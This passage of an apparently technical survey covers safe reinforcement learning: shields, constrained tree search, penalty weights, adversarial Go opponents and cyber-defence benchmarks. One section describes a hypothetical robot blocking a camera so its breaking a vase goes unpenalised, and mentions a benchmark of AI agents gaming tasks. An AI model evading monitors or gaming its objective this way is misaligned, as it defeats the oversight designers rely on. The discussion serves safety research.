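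In the LightDark task, the agent has to stop at a given point, but it can locate itself accurately only near a light some distance away. With an adaptive threshold and a target failure rate of 1%, ConstrainedZero failed in 1% of 100 runs and had an average return of 13.1. With a fixed threshold, it failed in 66% of runs and had an average return of 27.5. In a simulation of underground carbon storage with a target failure rate of 5%, it failed in 5% of runs with the adaptive threshold and 69% with the fixed one.

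Surprisingly, the stricter rule led to more failures, probably because the program gives every blocked action a score of zero. If it blocks every action, the scores are tied and the search no longer favours safer actions.

BetaZero also ran on LightDark with failure penalties between 10 and 1,000, but no setting matched ConstrainedZero's combination of return and safety. However, one failure in 100 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of several percent, so the experiment is too small to confirm that ConstrainedZero met its 1% target.

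### If the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee holds only within its model, so the shield gives no protection against dangers the model omits. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked as collisions, but it can't ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle.

Supporters of shields reply that the model only has to include what matters for safety. The drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the delivery address, and the Pac-Man shield ignored the coins. Someone still has to know how those safety-relevant parts behave, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption.

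The shield can also update its model while the agent is running. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for settings where mass, friction and gravity change between runs and the robot cannot observe them. The model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance, and the shield continually refits the weights to the robot's latest movements. For each proposed action, the shield predicts how far the robot will be from danger, subtracts a safety margin based on the model's recent errors, and blocks the action if the result is zero or negative.

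In tests with physical conditions outside the training range, combining this shield with a training method that discourages unsafe actions gave a better balance of return and safety than six other methods. In one task with a simulated car, the combination increased the running time from 3.9 to 5.1 seconds per episode.

If the prediction errors stay within the margin 98% of the time and a safe action is always available, at most 2% of steps are unsafe on average. This guarantee is modest, since it still allows an average of 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. Kwon and colleagues warn that such bounds can create false confidence, especially when the training data contain few extreme conditions.

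### If no safe action is left

Blocking actions can also rule out the only way to finish a task. If Route A closed, a rule that blocks routes with a failure probability above 0.1 would leave the agent with no route. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute a shield where no safe action exists. The designer then has to relax the requirement or specify a fallback, such as braking or landing. An agent might also get stuck somewhere safe from which it can't reach its goal. Sheng and colleagues built shields that prevent this by blocking actions that would make the goal unreachable.

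When harm is unavoidable, the adaptive shield takes the proposed action with the best safety score. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a filter with a similar aim. A critic predicts the worst harm that will follow an action, and a second network changes the action as little as it can to keep the robot safe. If no action is safe, the second network aims for the least predicted harm.

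The researchers tested the filter on a simulated humanoid robot that had to stay out of areas representing people. While walking, the robot stayed out in 99.95% of runs with the filter and 80.37% without it, and the filter preserved 97% of its return. When they pushed the robot, it stayed out in 85% of runs with the filter and 22% without it. It did so partly by losing its balance and falling away from the protected area, which reduced its average return from 123 to 80.

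### Critics without a formal guarantee

A learned critic can miss a danger that an exact calculation would find, and Zhang, Singh and colleagues say that their controller has no formal safety guarantee. *C-MCTS* argues that its training process leads to a safe agent. If the critic underestimates a cost, the agent exceeds the limit in the simulator, and the new data correct the estimate. If the critic overestimates a cost, the agent is merely too cautious. This works only if the simulator is accurate and only for situations that arise in it. In Rocksample, the agent was less safe when the training simulator overstated the sensor's accuracy by up to 32.5% than when the error was at most 11.7%.

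The main argument for learned critics is that exact calculation is often impossible. Oh and colleagues put the limit at about six continuous state variables, while the robots in their benchmark have more than 40 continuous observations. As a compromise, their filter for the simulated car learns a fallback policy but checks by simulation before each action that the fallback can still bring the car safely to a stop. If the simulation is accurate, a poor fallback policy makes the filter reject good actions but doesn't make it accept dangerous ones.

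## Whether tree search makes a learning agent safer

All four approaches to risk can use tree search, but researchers disagree about whether the search itself makes an agent safer. The argument for search is that it can simulate harm that would occur only several steps after an action, before the agent acts. A reactive policy, which goes straight from the current state to an action, avoids such harm only if its training covered it. The argument against is that search favours whatever scores best in the agent's world model. If the model leaves out a danger, or the penalty doesn't cover it, a more thorough search is more likely to find behaviour that scores well only because of that omission.

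Both effects can occur in the same agent. The dispute is about which is larger when the model and the penalty have their usual flaws.

### Bombs that explode ten steps later

*Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) tested look-ahead in Pommerman, a game in which players try to blow each other up. A bomb explodes ten steps after a player places it and kills anyone in its blast, including that player. The only reward comes at the end of the game.

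They calculated that a player who places a bomb on a typical starting board and then moves at random has about a 40% chance of dying in the blast. The chance of surviving five such bombs is about 8%. In the worst case, a narrow corridor, only one of 5⁹ (about 2 million) sequences of moves is safe. Agents that explore at random therefore often learn never to place bombs, which keeps them from blowing themselves up but leaves them unable to attack.

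The baseline was A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of the agent play at once and update a shared neural network. Kartal and colleagues ran 24 copies and let a tree search choose the moves for one of them. That copy's network learned from the reward as usual and also learned to imitate the search. The search was shallow, with only 75 or 150 simulations per move, because 10,000 would have taken hours.

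The agents trained on a small board against a single opponent, for 12 hours if the opponent stood still and for three days if it followed rules that made it good at dodging bombs. Agents with a demonstrator learned faster than plain A3C against both opponents, and reached better policies against the rule-following one. The demonstrator with 75 simulations worked better than the one with 150, probably because it could show more moves in the same time. At 150 simulations, three demonstrators did better than one, but six did no better than three.

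The scores exclude the games that the search played, so the network itself had improved. However, the published curves show reward, not deaths, and each averages only three training runs. The study also didn't compare the search with other safety methods, such as a fear penalty. Most importantly, the search ran on the game's own simulator, which always predicted correctly when and where a bomb would explode, so the result supports look-ahead for agents that have an accurate model.

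### Changing a policy only where data are plentiful

Many agents have to learn their model from limited data. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) starts from a baseline policy already in use and a record of what happened under it. Its algorithm, MCTS-SPIBB, estimates the transition probabilities from this record and counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action in that state exactly as often as the baseline does.

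Suppose the baseline chooses actions a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the record contains few examples of c and d. The new policy keeps c at 0.2 and d at 0.1, and gives the remaining 0.7 to whichever of a and b the search rates higher. The simulations follow the same rule at every state in the tree, drawing c and d at their baseline rates and choosing between a and b by UCT. The search therefore can't produce a plan that relies on taking rarely recorded actions more often than the baseline does.

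With enough simulations, the policy converges to that of an earlier algorithm, SPIBB, which guarantees with high probability that the policy's return is no more than a small margin below the baseline's. "Safe" here means no worse than the baseline, which is weaker than avoiding harm. If the baseline occasionally does something dangerous and the recorded data contain few examples of it, the new policy keeps doing it at the same rate.

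Castellini and colleagues compared MCTS-SPIBB with "Basic RL", which computes the best policy for the same estimated model without any restriction. They tested both on a 5-by-5 grid and on a ring of seven computers, in which each failed machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail and the agent can reboot one machine at a time. They generated 20 records for each amount of data. With very little data (two runs on the grid or five on the network), Basic RL fell below the baseline, but MCTS-SPIBB never did, even on average over the worst 15% of records. With more data, Basic RL sometimes did better.

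*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), which introduced SPIBB, has a similar result. When the baseline was already very good, several methods had similar average returns, but only the SPIBB methods remained safe in the worst 1% of runs.

In these experiments, the safety comes from the restriction, not the search. SPIBB, which has the same restriction but no tree search, performed almost identically. The search makes the method practical for larger problems because it plans only for the states the agent visits. SPIBB could handle at most 12 computers, while MCTS-SPIBB improved on the baseline with 35, which have about 34 billion possible states. With 35 computers, however, only 4% of actions had enough data for the policy to change them. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several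 agents. A follow-up, *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025), also scaled SPIBB up with dynamic programming, so tree search isn't the only way to do it.

Basic RL's failures support the case against search. It found the optimal policy for its model, but with little data that policy was worse than the baseline.

### Rare failures that the search never samples

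Even with a perfect simulator, a search can miss a danger by chance. If an action fails 1% of the time, 20 simulations of it have about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of showing no failure.

Suppose this action earns a reward of 10 and each failure incurs a penalty of 1,000, while a safe alternative earns 4. The risky action has an expected value of 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 0, so the agent should choose the safe one. But in 82% of decisions the search samples no failure and values the risky action at 10, so the agent chooses it. Raising the penalty to a million would make no difference in those decisions, because the search never applies it. In the other 18%, the search samples at least one failure and values the action at −40 or less, which is far too low.

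If an action fails once in 100 tries on average, a search must simulate it about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, or about 3,000 times if the action fails once in 1,000 tries. The search also has to divide its simulations among many branches. With four actions per state and an even split, a search of 1,000 rounds tries each sequence of three actions only about 16 times.

UCT gives more simulations to actions that look good, so it keeps testing an overrated action and may discover its failures if enough rounds remain. A value network or safety critic can also help, because it learns from failures in many earlier runs. A reactive policy can learn from the same runs, though, so this isn't an advantage of search.

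### Model errors that grow with depth

Errors in a learned model accumulate along a simulated path. Suppose that at each step the model misjudges the probability of any outcome by at most ε. After t steps, its probabilities for where the agent will be can be off by as much as tε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its prediction of the average reward at that point can also be off by tε. Over a path of h steps, the error in the total reward can therefore reach

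ε(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (h − 1)) = εh(h − 1)/2

With ε = 0.01, the worst-case error is 0.45 for a path of 10 steps and 12.25 for a path of 50, about 27 times as large. In practice, some errors cancel out, and discounting gives less weight to distant ones.

The search adds to the problem by selecting plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is about 1.5 too high. With 1,000 plans, it is about 3.2 too high. A deeper search compares more plans, and its estimates also have larger errors.

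A shorter search reduces both problems but can miss delayed dangers. In Pommerman, a five-step simulation would end before the bomb exploded. Running more simulations doesn't help if the model omits the danger. In the C-MCTS test, a rival search planned with a model that left out wind, and the wind blew the agent into unsafe squares.

### Cost estimates that are too low

The same preference for favourable errors affects learned costs. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that when an agent exceeds its cost limit, the algorithm shifts it towards the actions with the lowest estimated cost, and some of those estimates are low only by mistake.

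For example, suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 8 in three cases out of four, so its average is 9. The algorithm uses the lower estimate to calculate the cost of earlier actions, which passes the error on to them. Dangerous states look safer than they are, and the agent enters them in pursuit of reward.

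Gao and colleagues checked for this bias in two established methods for limiting cost, CPO and a Lagrangian method. In several environments, the predicted costs were consistently lower than the true averages over 1,000 runs of the current policy.

Their remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The extra cost grows if the predictions are too low, shrinks if they are too high, and fades out during training. They tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using a cost limit of 25 and six training runs per method. MICE broke the cost limit much less than the other methods and earned similar or higher rewards. In the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

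Adding the same cost everywhere was less effective. Gao and colleagues tried adding 3, 5 and 15, all of which reduced the return. Adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so a larger fixed cost didn't reliably make the agent safer. Using the higher of two separate cost predictions reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

None of these agents used tree search, but a search that relies on a learned critic has the same weakness. If the critic's errors are random, the dangerous actions that survive pruning are the ones whose risk the critic underestimates. The search then compares the remaining actions on reward alone, and dangerous actions often have high rewards.

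### Go programs and opponents trained to beat them

Go can be used to study search without model error, because the rules specify exactly what each move does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a neural network with MCTS. They trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent could only make legal moves, but it could query a copy of KataGo's network while planning. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

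The opponent won nearly every game by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged, even though human amateurs could beat the opponent. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of games with 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour even on powerful home computers.

KataGo's developer then added examples of these positions to its training. This stopped the original opponent from winning until it was trained further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent and training the program to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's usual neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. Newly trained opponents beat all three defences.

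| Study | Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Games lost to the trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Original | None | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Wang and colleagues | Original | 1 million | 82% |
| Wang and colleagues | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| Wang and colleagues | With added examples, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Wang and colleagues | With added examples, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
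| Tseng and colleagues | With added examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues | After nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The opponents differ between versions, and some of the figures for very large searches come from only 40 or 50 games. Still, for the same version and opponent, more search always meant fewer losses. Training new opponents to attack the defended programs also took more computing power than training them to attack the original, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence work.

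The weakness was in how KataGo's network evaluated positions. In the games it lost, KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the decisive loss. A search can correct such an error only if its simulations reach the loss. A robot's search has the same limitation if its value network overrates a situation that leads to a crash.

Go is a harsher test than most robots face because a Go opponent can adapt to an agent's mistakes, unlike wind or a slippery floor. The Go results are therefore more relevant to agents that face opponents, such as those that defend computer networks.

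### Loopholes in the penalty

An agent that searches with a perfect model and accurate values can still do harm if the penalty is wrong. The penalty may leave out some harms, or the agent may be able to avoid the penalty without avoiding the harm. The speeding cost in *CRAX*, for example, is flat, so an agent that gains enough by speeding faces no extra penalty for going as fast as it can.

Instructions can have similar gaps. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how often AI agents game their tasks, asks an agent to win a chess or Go game from a favourable position. The task is meant to measure the agent's own playing ability, but the rules don't explicitly forbid using a chess or Go engine. An agent that cared only about winning would use one if it could.

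The earlier example of the robot and the vase shows why search might find such loopholes sooner. With a penalty of 3 for breaking the vase, the detour returned 44 and the direct route 43. Now suppose the penalty applies only if a camera records the break, and the robot can block the camera by pushing a box, which adds a fifth step to the direct route. This route still breaks the vase, but it returns 45 because it avoids the penalty.

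With four possible moves at each step, a robot that moves at random takes this exact route once in 1,024 attempts on average. A search with 10,000 random simulations would try it about ten times before the robot's first move. A robot without search might also find the route, but only after many more attempts in the real room, which would give its designer more time to notice the problem.

Tree search finds both this loophole and the only safe way out of a corridor in Pommerman because it is good at finding rare sequences of actions that score well, whether or not the designer would approve of them. It also lets the designer inspect the planned route before the robot moves, but this helps only if someone checks the plan for harm separately from its score.

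### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The studies above don't isolate the effect of search. The Pommerman study varied the amount of search but always used an accurate simulator. Castellini and colleagues varied the number of simulations only to check that their policy approaches SPIBB's. In their safety tests, they varied the amount of data and kept the number of simulations at 10,000. The Go studies varied the amount of search, but they used a perfect model and a hostile opponent.

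A better test would train one agent and then run it with no search and with 20, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulations per move. It would repeat these runs with an exact model, a model learned from little data and a model that omits one hazard, and with both a complete penalty and one that has a known loophole. It would count actual harm separately from the penalty, so that the agent couldn't appear safer just by avoiding the penalty. The agent without search should also get extra training that uses as much computing power as the search.

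If look-ahead has the larger effect, harm should fall as the number of simulations rises, even with moderately flawed models and penalties. If the search mainly exploits mistakes in the model or penalty, harm should fall only with the exact model and complete penalty. In the other conditions, harm should level off or start to rise while the harm predicted by the search continues to fall. Serious failures are rare, so the experiment would need about 2,300 runs in each condition to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%.

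## How much task performance safety costs

Keeping an agent out of danger usually lowers its return. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the safest way to do a task may yield less return than a riskier one. The rest comes from the algorithm, which may give up more return than the safety requirement demands, or break the safety limit and still achieve a low return. Researchers often report only the total loss, which makes safety seem to require a larger loss than it does.

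### The frontier and its slope

The Pareto frontier shows the unavoidable part. It is the set of policies for which return cannot rise unless cost rises too. For the two routes it is a straight line:

| Policy | Probability of failure | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always Route B | 0.2 | 10 |
| Each route half the time | 0.1 | 7 |
| Always Route A | 0 | 4 |

Lowering the failure probability by 0.1 reduces the return by 3 units anywhere on this line, so its slope is 30 units of return per unit of failure probability. The agent changes routes when the penalty weight equals this slope.

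The choice of λ therefore sets the agent's point on the frontier. The agent moves towards safety as long as the slope is below λ, because the penalties it avoids then exceed the return it gives up. On a straight stretch the slope is constant, so the agent either moves all the way to the safe end or doesn't move at all. For example, raising λ from 29 to 31 cuts the return from 10 to 4 and the failure rate from 20% to zero.

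When the frontier bends, the designer can set λ to select an intermediate level of risk. Suppose Route C, which fails with probability 0.1, returned 8 instead of 6. It would then lie above the line, and the frontier would have a slope of 20 between B and C and 40 between C and A. Any λ between 20 and 40 would select Route C. Halving the risk would lower the return by 2, and removing the other half would lower it by another 4. If the agent may randomise, the frontier never bends the other way, so each further equal reduction in risk lowers the return by at least as much as the one before.

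Designers rarely know the shape of the frontier between task performance and safety in advance. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to fixed penalties because nobody can check before training which penalty weight matches a given safety requirement. They also doubt that designers need the whole frontier. For most safety requirements, lowering cost past some point no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and designers can set that point directly as a limit.

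### Three tree searches under the same limits

Kurečka and colleagues measured how close three tree searches come to the frontier between return and safety. T-UCT stores a trade-off curve at every node, CC-POMCP uses one adjustable penalty weight, and RAMCP searches for return alone and applies the safety limit afterwards.

In the Avoid task, a robot collects gold in a grid maze for a reward of 1 per piece. Stepping on a trap has a set probability of destroying the robot, which incurs a cost of 1 and ends the run. In some versions the robot can also slip sideways. SoftAvoid uses the same maps, but stepping on a trap always incurs a cost equal to that probability, and the run continues. In Manhattan, a vehicle drives through a street map with 250 junctions, where travel times vary randomly based on real traffic data. Maintenance requests periodically come in from eight places, and the agent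 can accept or decline them. Reaching the place earns a reward of 1, and arriving late incurs a cost of 0.1.

The researchers generated 128 small maps of 6 by 6 squares with five pieces of gold, and 64 large maps of 25 by 25 squares with 50 pieces. They varied the cost limit and other settings to get 1,144 configurations on the small maps, 2,304 on the large maps and 600 in Manhattan, and ran each configuration 300 times. They gave all three algorithms the same time per decision, but RAMCP overran, taking more than twice as long as the others on the small maps.

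The table gives the share of configurations in which each algorithm stayed within the cost limit when given the longest time per decision. The strict test required the average cost over the 300 runs to be at or below the limit. The lenient test required statistical confidence, based on those runs, that the true cost was no more than 0.05 above the limit.

| Task | T-UCT (strict / lenient) | CC-POMCP (strict / lenient) | RAMCP (strict / lenient) |
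|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small maps | 78% / 87% | 59% / 64% | 69% / 79% |
| Avoid, large maps | 76% / 94% | 77% / 94% | 40% / 59% |
| SoftAvoid, small maps | 96% / 99% | 92% / 97% | 70% / 90% |
| SoftAvoid, large maps | 81% / 100% | 91% / 100% | 52% / 67% |
| Manhattan | 75% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 25% / 45% |

CC-POMCP scored best on the strict test in Manhattan because it refused almost all maintenance requests. T-UCT earned up to ten times as much reward there and, like CC-POMCP, passed the lenient test in every configuration. The strict test favours agents that hardly act, because their measured average stays far below the limit. T-UCT aims to use the whole limit, so chance alone will often push its average slightly above it.

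The rewards in Manhattan suggest that CC-POMCP's penalty weight, λ, was far off. If a request has a 50% chance of making the vehicle late, accepting it adds 1 to the return and 0.05 to the expected cost. Ignoring the time the trip takes, the agent should refuse only if λ is above 20, and the threshold is higher for requests less likely to make the vehicle late. Kurečka and colleagues blame the slow convergence of λ and the flaw in how CC-POMCP updates its limit.

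RAMCP had the opposite fault and often broke the limit. With a limit of zero it was about as safe as the others, but it became less safe as the limit rose, because it could detect whether an action had a cost but not how large the cost was. In the configurations where both RAMCP and T-UCT kept to the limit, their returns were mostly similar, though T-UCT earned notably more on the large SoftAvoid maps.

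On the small maps, T-UCT found nearly the best possible trade-offs between return and safety. Safety limits don't explain most of CC-POMCP's lost return in Manhattan, since another planner kept to the same limits and achieved a far higher return.

### Robots in Safety Gym

Learning algorithms without tree search have lost much more task performance to safety. OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, and Ray and colleagues used it to compare five algorithms. Its 18 tasks use three simulated robots: Point, which slides and turns on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, among either a few hazards or many. The limit was 25 steps with unsafe contact per run of 1,000 steps.

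PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms, ignored the cost. The other three were their Lagrangian versions and CPO, which tries to enforce the limit at each update. The researchers scaled the results so that PPO scored 1 for both its return and the amount by which it exceeded the limit:

| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
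| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost about 70% to 76% of the return. CPO kept most of its return but far exceeded the limit, which overturned an earlier result that had favoured CPO. Adding the Lagrange multiplier to TRPO cut its return by 55% on the tasks with few hazards and by 86% on those with many.

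Crowded rooms probably force any safe robot to slow down, so part of that increase may be unavoidable. The results for Doggo are harder to explain that way. Plain TRPO taught it to walk, with a return of 0.69. With a multiplier, TRPO's return was 0.05 and PPO's was zero. Yet the same methods found safe policies with useful returns for the Point robot, so they could handle hazards when the robot didn't also have to learn to walk. The algorithms failed to learn walking and hazard avoidance together, and nobody had calculated what return a safe Doggo could achieve. The experiment also used only three training runs per task, with settings tuned by hand.

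### Industrial planning with a known best answer

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers separate the two kinds of loss. The benchmark has nine industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power plants, ordering stock and blending raw materials. For many of these, conventional optimisation software can find the highest return possible without breaking any constraint. If a learner's return is lower, safety didn't require the difference.

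Ramanujam and colleagues trained eight safe-learning algorithms, none of which used tree search, with a cost limit of 25. On five of the nine problems, at least one algorithm kept its average cost within the limit over ten test runs:

| Problem | Algorithms within the limit | Best safe return | Best learned return within the limit | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor maintenance | 1 of 8 | −1,222 | −1,273 | 4% |
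| Power-grid expansion | 4 of 8 | −268 | −298 | 11% |
| Power-plant scheduling | 5 of 8 | −197,258 | −218,334 | 11% |
| Battery storage | 6 of 8 | −54,173 | −68,691 | 27% |
| Stock ordering | 8 of 8 | 11,266 | 7,599 | 33% |

TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier was the most reliable method, meeting the cost limit on all five problems. CPO, FOCOPS and OnCRPO each met it on four. OnCRPO switches between raising reward and cutting cost depending on whether it is over the limit. P3O, whose penalty adapts during training, met the limit on three. The three methods that learn from stored past experience did worst. SACLag met the limit on two problems, and SACPID and DDPGLag each met it on one. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that old data give a misleading estimate of the current policy's cost.

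On the other four problems, no algorithm met the limit. In blending, where the best safe return is 1,800, six of the eight algorithms earned about zero and had costs of 180 or more. In two versions of a chemical production problem, every algorithm lost money and exceeded the limit, although a safe schedule would have earned 364. These agents did badly on both safety and return, so a trade-off between the two can't explain their results.

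In the stock-ordering problem, a simple rule of ordering a fixed amount whenever stock fell to a set level earned 10,949, within 3% of the best return and 44% more than the best learner. Ramanujam and colleagues don't give the rule's cost, so the comparison is incomplete.

Some learners beat the best safe return by breaking the constraints. On power-grid expansion, where building generators and lines lowers the return, DDPGLag had the highest return, at −19, compared with −268 for the best safe plan. It did this by leaving demand for electricity unmet, which gave it a cost of 689,140.

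### Penalties that are too small or too large

A penalty that is too small lowers the agent's score without changing what it does. At λ = 29, Route B is worth 4.2 instead of 10, but the agent still takes it every time. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the *Safety Gym* benchmark describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines.

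A penalty that is too large can leave the agent doing nothing. Suppose only Route A is open, and the agent can also stay where it is for a return of 0. A skilled agent never fails on Route A, so its return is 4 whatever the penalty. But a beginner might fail on 30% of its attempts, so its expected return is 4 − 0.3λ. If λ is above 13.3, the beginner learns to stay put and never gets the practice that would make the route safe. Starting with a small penalty and raising it later avoids this, but the agent fails more often during training.

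A very strict limit can have the same effect. In an experiment in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), lowering the cost limit made a CPO agent fail less often and behave more cautiously. At a limit of 0.01, it didn't move and learned nothing about the task. The researchers attribute this to penalties early in training, whose effect the agent struggles to unlearn because it then explores only a small part of its surroundings. Resetting the network can restore exploration, but when they tried this with another algorithm, failures during training rose significantly.

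In *RLVP* (2026), task success fell to zero in every training run when agents were trained on a penalty with no reward for completing the task. The researchers call this outcome the "inaction trap". They recommend keeping the task reward as the main signal and pairing each penalty with a credit for the correct behaviour, because the agent can learn only what to avoid from a penalty. Removing the credit slowed learning and made it less stable.

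Large penalties also make learning noisier, as Belouadah and colleagues point out. On Route B, the penalty alone has a standard deviation of 0.4λ from run to run. An average over 100 runs is therefore typically off by 1.6 at λ = 40 and by 16 at λ = 400. The larger error hides differences of a few points between actions with similar risks.

No single penalty weight suits every task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) studies agents with a safeguard that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, and adds a penalty for proposing unsafe actions. For a pendulum and an energy system, every weight the researchers tried gave stable learning and fewer interventions by the safeguard. A simulated quadrotor needed the higher weights. In a navigation task with an obstacle always between the start and the goal, a low weight worked best.

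Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. A parked robot harms nobody, but in the power-grid problem, building too little was itself the violation.

### Return lost while the weight settles

Algorithms that adjust λ automatically can lose return before λ reaches the right value. In the two-route example, with a step size of 1 and a cost limit of 0.1, an agent that starts at λ = 100 always takes Route A. Its cost is 0, so λ falls by 0.1 per update and takes 700 updates to reach 30. Until then the agent earns 4 per run, while the best policy within the limit earns 7. Because the agent is safe throughout, a designer who watches only the cost won't notice the lost return.

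Jumping straight to the best λ for the current policy doesn't help. The Lagrangian's λ term, λ(d − Cost), is a straight line in λ, so its minimum is always at one end of the permitted range. λ therefore drops to 0 whenever the agent is within the limit and rises to its maximum whenever the agent is over it. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this "bang-bang" behaviour and replace the straight line with an objective whose best λ can lie between the extremes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) keeps gradual updates and treats training as a control problem. Its controller estimates the disturbances that push the cost off target and compensates for them, which reduced oscillation in simulated tests.

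### When safety costs nothing

If Route A also returned 10, the frontier would shrink to a single point, and any penalty above zero would make the agent choose the safe route without losing return. The satellite that earned reward only for reaching the right orbit was such a case.

Safety also reduces task performance less when failure interrupts the task. In Avoid, a robot that expects to collect three more pieces of gold loses 0.6 of expected return by stepping on a trap that destroys it with probability 0.2, so even an agent with no risk penalty has a reason to avoid traps. In SoftAvoid, the robot continues after stepping on a trap, so it lacks this reason to avoid them.

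An agent can also become safer without losing return if its current policy lies below the frontier. Yu and colleagues tested their method in six settings of HASARD, a benchmark of tasks in 3D game worlds. It met the cost limit in all six, and in several it had both a higher average reward and a lower average cost than the human baseline players. Those players could therefore have been safer without earning less reward. Once an agent reaches the frontier, however, any further gain in safety reduces its return.

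## Searching for network-defence policies against an attacker

A network defender can nearly always make a network safer by taking machines out of service, but people then can't use them. The defender has the same trade-off as a robot among hazards, but also faces an opponent trying to cause the harm.

In automated cyber defence, an agent monitors a network for signs of an intruder and chooses how to respond. It can analyse a machine for malware or start a decoy, a fake service that blocks and exposes an attacker who tries to exploit it. It can also remove malware, but this works only until the attacker gains administrator access. After that, the agent has to restore the machine to a clean state, which interrupts service to its users. The agent's security policy determines which action to take, and on which machine, based on incomplete and noisy alerts.

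### The CAGE simulations

Most researchers compare such agents on the CAGE challenges, a series of simulated networks described in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). CAGE-2 has 13 machines in three subnets. The attacker starts on a user machine and must pass through the enterprise servers to reach the operational server, which runs a critical service. It follows one of two scripts. In "B-line", the attacker uses prior knowledge of the layout to head almost straight for the operational server, while in "Meander" it takes over each subnet before moving to the next. The defender has 145 possible actions, and a run lasts up to 100 steps.

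CAGE-4 is larger, with five defending agents that each guard part of a network. The network's layout changes from run to run, and each run lasts 500 steps. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that simulated users work on the machines and occasionally fall for a phishing attack, which gives the attacker access to another machine. Actions also take time; a restore, for example, takes five steps.

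Both simulations combine every kind of harm into one reward. The CAGE-2 values below come from the model in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024). The CAGE-4 column is based on *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), an audit of that benchmark.

| Event | CAGE-2 | CAGE-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has administrator access to a user machine | −0.1 per step | No direct penalty |
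| Attacker has administrator access to an enterprise or operational machine | −1 per step | No direct penalty |
| Attacker disrupts a critical service | −10 per step | Penalty |
| Users lose work or can't reach a service | No separate penalty | Penalty |
| Defender restores a machine | −1 | −1 (missing from the official reward tables) |

The best possible score in CAGE-2 is 0, which *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes as a perfect defence.

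These penalties let the agent trade one kind of harm against another, with no limit on the total. In CAGE-2, restoring a user machine incurs the same penalty as leaving it under the attacker's control for ten steps, while restoring an enterprise server incurs the same penalty as leaving it compromised for one. A score of −16 could mean sixteen restores alone, or one step of outage on the operational server plus some smaller penalties. An operator might accept the sixteen restores but not the outage, yet the agent receives the same score for both.

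### Changing the size and ratio of the penalties

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) varied these prices in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*. They started from the winning entry in the CAGE-2 competition, which combines the PPO algorithm with a fixed rule for placing decoys. They trained it 15 times under each set of penalties and scored every agent with the original ones over 100 steps:

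| Penalties during training | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.1, 1 and 10) | −15.99 | −17.00 |
| All divided by ten | −15.95 | −43.70 |
| All multiplied by ten | −16.13 | −17.24 |
| Uneven (0.1, 10 and 100) | −15.68 | −42.21 |
| Original, plus 0.1 for each step without a penalty | −15.46 | −17.01 |
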